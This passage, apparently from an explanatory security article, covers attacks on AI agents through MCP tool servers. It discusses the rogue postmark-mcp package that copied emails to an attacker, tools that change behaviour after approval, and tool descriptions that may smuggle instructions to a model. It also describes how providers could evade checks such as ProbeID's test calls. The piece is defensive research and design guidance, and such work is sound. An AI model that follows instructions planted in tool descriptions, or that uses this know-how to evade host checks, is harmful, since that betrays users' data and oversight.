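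Koi described a tool with 1,500 downloads a week that had earned trust over months. Other accounts suggest a much shorter history. The Hacker News (2025) gives 1,643 downloads in total, and Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the package to 15 September and the hostile version to two days later. If those dates are right, the fifteen clean versions were all released within two days, and a host that trusted packages after a set number of clean releases would have been easy to fool.

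According to Koi, nothing else changed in version 1.0.16, so a check of the tool definitions would have found no difference. The developer's signature would still have verified, because the same person made every release. Users who had pinned version 1.0.15 were safe. But users could best have caught the problem before first installing the npm package, by checking whether it came from Postmark.

### Trust on first use

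A host can store a server's key when it first connects and check that the server presents the same key on every later connection. This is called *trust on first use*, and the best-known example is SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The draft *SSH Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen, 2003) describes a local database that links each server's name, as the user typed it, to the server's public key. The final version, *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006), is an internet standard.

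On the first connection, SSH programs usually show a fingerprint of the server's key and ask the user to accept it. If she accepts a false key, the result is the same as giving a petname to an impostor. Kraishan recommends a similar approach for MCP: hosts store each server's hostname and a hash of its package, and tell the user if either changes.

Another weakness appears when the key changes. IT World Canada's *Can't log into GitHub?* reported that GitHub replaced one of its SSH keys in March 2023 because the private key had briefly appeared in a public repository. GitHub's *We updated our RSA SSH host key* (2023) reproduces the warning users then saw: "IT IS POSSIBLE THAT SOMEONE IS DOING SOMETHING NASTY!", followed by a note that the key might simply have changed. One developer asked a Perl mailing list which had happened, and Mottram (2023), in *Re: github changed ssh key?*, answered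 with a link to GitHub's announcement. Automated jobs couldn't check this way, and in EPICS Tech-talk's *GitHub's new rsa ssh host-key* (2023), a user reported more than 100 emails about failed jobs.

### Telling a new key from a new owner

A host needs evidence from outside the connection to tell a legitimate key rotation from a takeover. If the old key is still secret, the provider can use it to sign the new one, as the operators of the DNS root do. That doesn't work after a leak, because the thief can sign a replacement too. GitHub had keys of two other types, and people who used those noticed no change. A provider could similarly give each host a second public key at the start, keep the matching private key offline, and use it only to confirm replacements.

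| What the host sees | Possible explanations | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A new key signed by the old one | Routine rotation, or a thief with the old key | Accept after a waiting period, and notify the user and the provider's known contact |
| A new key signed by the offline key | Replacement after a loss or leak | Accept, and reject the old key from then on |
| A new key without either signature | A lost key, a new owner of the domain, or an attack | Stop until the user has asked the provider by a route she already trusts |
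| The old key at a new domain | A move, a sale, or a stolen key | Stop and ask the user |

The waiting period gives the real provider time to object.

A sale is harder to detect because a buyer who receives the domain and every key can pass all these checks. The business owner would have to learn of the sale from the firm, public company records or a registry that tracks changes of owner, such as the one Courtney and colleagues propose.

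### What each check detects

Storing a key is only one of several checks that a host can make:

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trust on first use | A different key under a known name | A false key on first contact, and anything the key's holder does |
| Pinning a version | Nothing, but it keeps new releases from being installed unseen | Changes in unpinned libraries and in services that run elsewhere |
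| Hashing the definition | Any edit to the fields in the hash | Changed code behind the same definition |
| Signing the package | Changes by anyone without the signing key | A harmful release by the signer or a key thief |
| A public log of changes | A release that the provider didn't make, if somebody checks | Harm in a release that the provider did make |

Each check also has a cost. A pinned version, for instance, keeps its security flaws until someone updates it.

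The definition hash gives the most misleading reassurance, because a definition only describes the code. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) reports two real servers that changed behaviour while the relevant definition stayed the same. The November 2025 version of a Git server wrongly treated one argument as a command option and created a file, whereas the December version rejected the same call. The database server DBHub altered data in its read-only mode in version 0.22.2, but version 0.22.6 blocked this. Both changes were repairs, but the hash would also stay the same if a server went back to the faulty version.

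A tool can even change between the user's approval and the call. If the agent leaves out the `private` argument, GitHub's MCP server creates a public repository in version 1.3 but a private one in version 1.4. An agent that has read the newer definition can safely leave the argument out. If the server's operator goes back to version 1.3 while the call waits for approval, the call will create a public repository. In a test with an invented tool, Kim and Kang updated the tool during this delay, and all 12 waiting calls had the new effect. A host should therefore record the tool's version and definition with each waiting call, and ask the user again if either changes.

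### ProbeID: checking a tool by its answers

To notice changed code, a host has to look at what the tool does. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, do this with recorded test calls:

1. When a tool is first approved, ProbeID generates up to 512 valid test calls and stores the tool's answers. The calls include extreme values, each choice in a fixed list, and cases with optional arguments left out.
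2. Before a later use, it secretly draws a random sample of these calls and sends them to every tool that might be the original.
3. It removes details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and scores how far each answer is from the stored one, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different.
4. It picks the tool with the lowest average score. If even that score is too high, or the two lowest are too close together, it abstains.

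With a single candidate, such as a known server that may have new code, ProbeID only checks whether the average is too high. If it abstains, the host can fail closed or ask the user.

The number of test calls depends mainly on how differently an impostor behaves. Let *g* be the behavioural gap, which is how much higher the closest wrong tool's true average score is than the right tool's. Let *N* be the number of candidates and *d* the allowed probability of error. Picking the lowest score gives the right tool with a probability of at least 1 − *d* if the number of test calls *m* satisfies

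m > (2/g²) ln(2N/d)

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the average of *m* independent scores is off by *e* or more at 2exp(−2me²). For *N* candidates, the probability that any average is that far off is at most *N* times this bound. The right tool must have the lowest average if every average is off by less than g/2. Setting *e* to g/2 and the total bound to *d* gives the formula.

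For an allowed error of 5%, the formula gives these numbers:

| Behavioural gap *g* | Candidates *N* | Test calls to each candidate | Test calls in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 48 | 480 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 67 | 6,700 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 4,794 | 47,940 |

Adding 90 impostors requires only 19 more calls to each candidate, but an impostor that behaves almost like the real tool takes many more calls to detect. If it answers every test call exactly as the real tool does, the gap is zero and no number of calls will expose it. The formula also applies only when the real tool is among the candidates and ProbeID always picks one. If ProbeID may abstain, it needs four times as many calls to guarantee that it names the right tool, or 192 in the first row.

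### Results with an agent and with real servers

Chen and colleagues tested ProbeID on 16 agent tasks that used servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They replaced these servers with copies that had identical definitions but returned some wrong values. A task was *tainted* if the agent received at least one wrong value. ProbeID reduced the number of tainted tasks from 15 to 9 and the number of wrong answers from 93 to 20. It refused 102 calls to the copies and none to the genuine servers. The benchmark scored every task as successful in all conditions, so a company that only checked whether its agents finished their tasks would not have detected the problem.

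The remaining wrong answers came from two tools whose test calls never reached the altered code. One calculated a property of a matrix that the user had to create first. The test calls named matrices that didn't exist, so the real tool and the copy returned the same error. The other converted batches of units, and ProbeID could generate only seven different test calls for it.

ProbeID's first version also needed about 500 test calls for each check. A simpler version, which counts each answer as either identical or different, left 8 tainted tasks and needed at most 32 calls per check. It was more sensitive because one wrong field in a long answer counts as a full difference. It loses that advantage with tools whose answers normally vary.

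In a separate census, Chen and colleagues repeated the same calls to 59 tools on 16 real servers for eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their answers beyond their normal variation, although the servers' recorded versions stayed the same. Three of them report the weather, so their answers should change. A tool that recommends Amazon documentation drifted gradually until its answers no longer matched the stored ones at all. The other three changed after a reinstallation of the same version, apparently because it brought in a different library version that changed the error messages. None of these changes suggests an attack, but they show that pinning a server's version does not guarantee that its tools will keep behaving the same way.

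When Chen and colleagues applied the simpler check to the final census data, it refused only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it missed had one test call each, which was too few to justify a refusal.

### What test calls cannot establish

ProbeID checks only the answers, so it would have passed `postmark-mcp`, which sent the hidden copy to the attacker and the usual confirmation to the agent. Detecting the copy requires watching the program's network traffic or reading its code.

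Some test calls are also unsafe, since testing `send_invoice` would send somebody an invoice. Chen and colleagues used only read-only tools or isolated copies that they could reset. Resetting also matters for accuracy. When a counter increased on every call, even the genuine tool stopped matching its stored answers, and ProbeID abstained in all 30 trials. With a fresh copy each time, it identified the tool in all 30. An accounting firm could offer a test server, but a dishonest firm could leave the test server unchanged and alter only the real one.

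ProbeID will also accept a compromised tool, and may reject a repaired one, if the tool was already compromised when ProbeID recorded its answers. A provider that learns to recognise the test calls can answer those correctly and cheat on the rest. Legitimate updates that change the answers need new recordings, so somebody has to decide whether an update is legitimate, which the test was meant to determine.

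### When to ask for approval again

The strictest rule is to ask whenever anything in a tool's definition changes. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) proposes asking only when a tool can accept something new. In one release of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, the command tool gained an argument called `shell`. All earlier calls still worked, but the agent could now choose which program interpreted a command, so a rule the user had written for one interpreter might no longer protect her.

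They compared four rules on 604 releases of 39 servers. The third column is calculated from their figures for widely used third-party servers, which had 228 updates:

| When the host asks | Questions in total | Questions per third-party update | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The definition changes at all | 2,004 | 8.3 | Many questions about mere rewording |
| The arguments change at all | 1,197 | 4.9 | Asks even when a tool can do less than before |
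| The tool can accept something new | 645 | 2.7 | Ignores changed descriptions |
| Old calls may no longer work | 617 | 2.6 | Misses 412 changes that let a tool accept more |

The third rule requires only slightly more questions than the fourth and is much safer. But none of the four rules detects a change in a tool's code if its definition stays the same. The counts also exclude newly added tools, which require a question under every rule.

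Few hosts apply any such rule. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP products in September 2026 and could determine the behaviour of six. None of the six asked for approval again when a tool's arguments widened. One of them, a software kit from Vercel, has an optional check that compares descriptions, titles and arguments, but it leaves each application to store the approved version and decide how to handle differences.

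A workable policy for a host is to treat changes according to the harm they could do:

- **Stop immediately** if the server's key or domain changes without the evidence described above, or if a tool fails its test calls.
- **Ask before the next use** if a tool that sends data, spends money or changes records can accept something new, or if a server adds such a tool.
- **Hold a new description back** from the model until someone has reviewed it, because it may contain instructions to the model. If the arguments have changed as well, the host should hold back the whole tool.
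- **Keep the approved version** of a program on the user's computer until someone has reviewed the next one, but review security fixes quickly.
- **Accept and record** changes that only restrict what a tool can do. A provider could hide changed code behind such an update, so for payments the host should ask here too.

The host should combine all the changes in an update into one question that describes their effect, such as "Our accountants' invoicing tool can now send copies to other addresses. Allow this?" That would reduce the 2.7 questions per update to one at most. An owner with ten servers that each update twice a month could still face 20 questions a month. Ameur and colleagues expect users to start approving such requests without reading them, but they haven't measured how many of these users would consider unnecessary. A company can give the reviews to one administrator, while a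 small business owner can reduce them most easily by removing servers she no longer uses.
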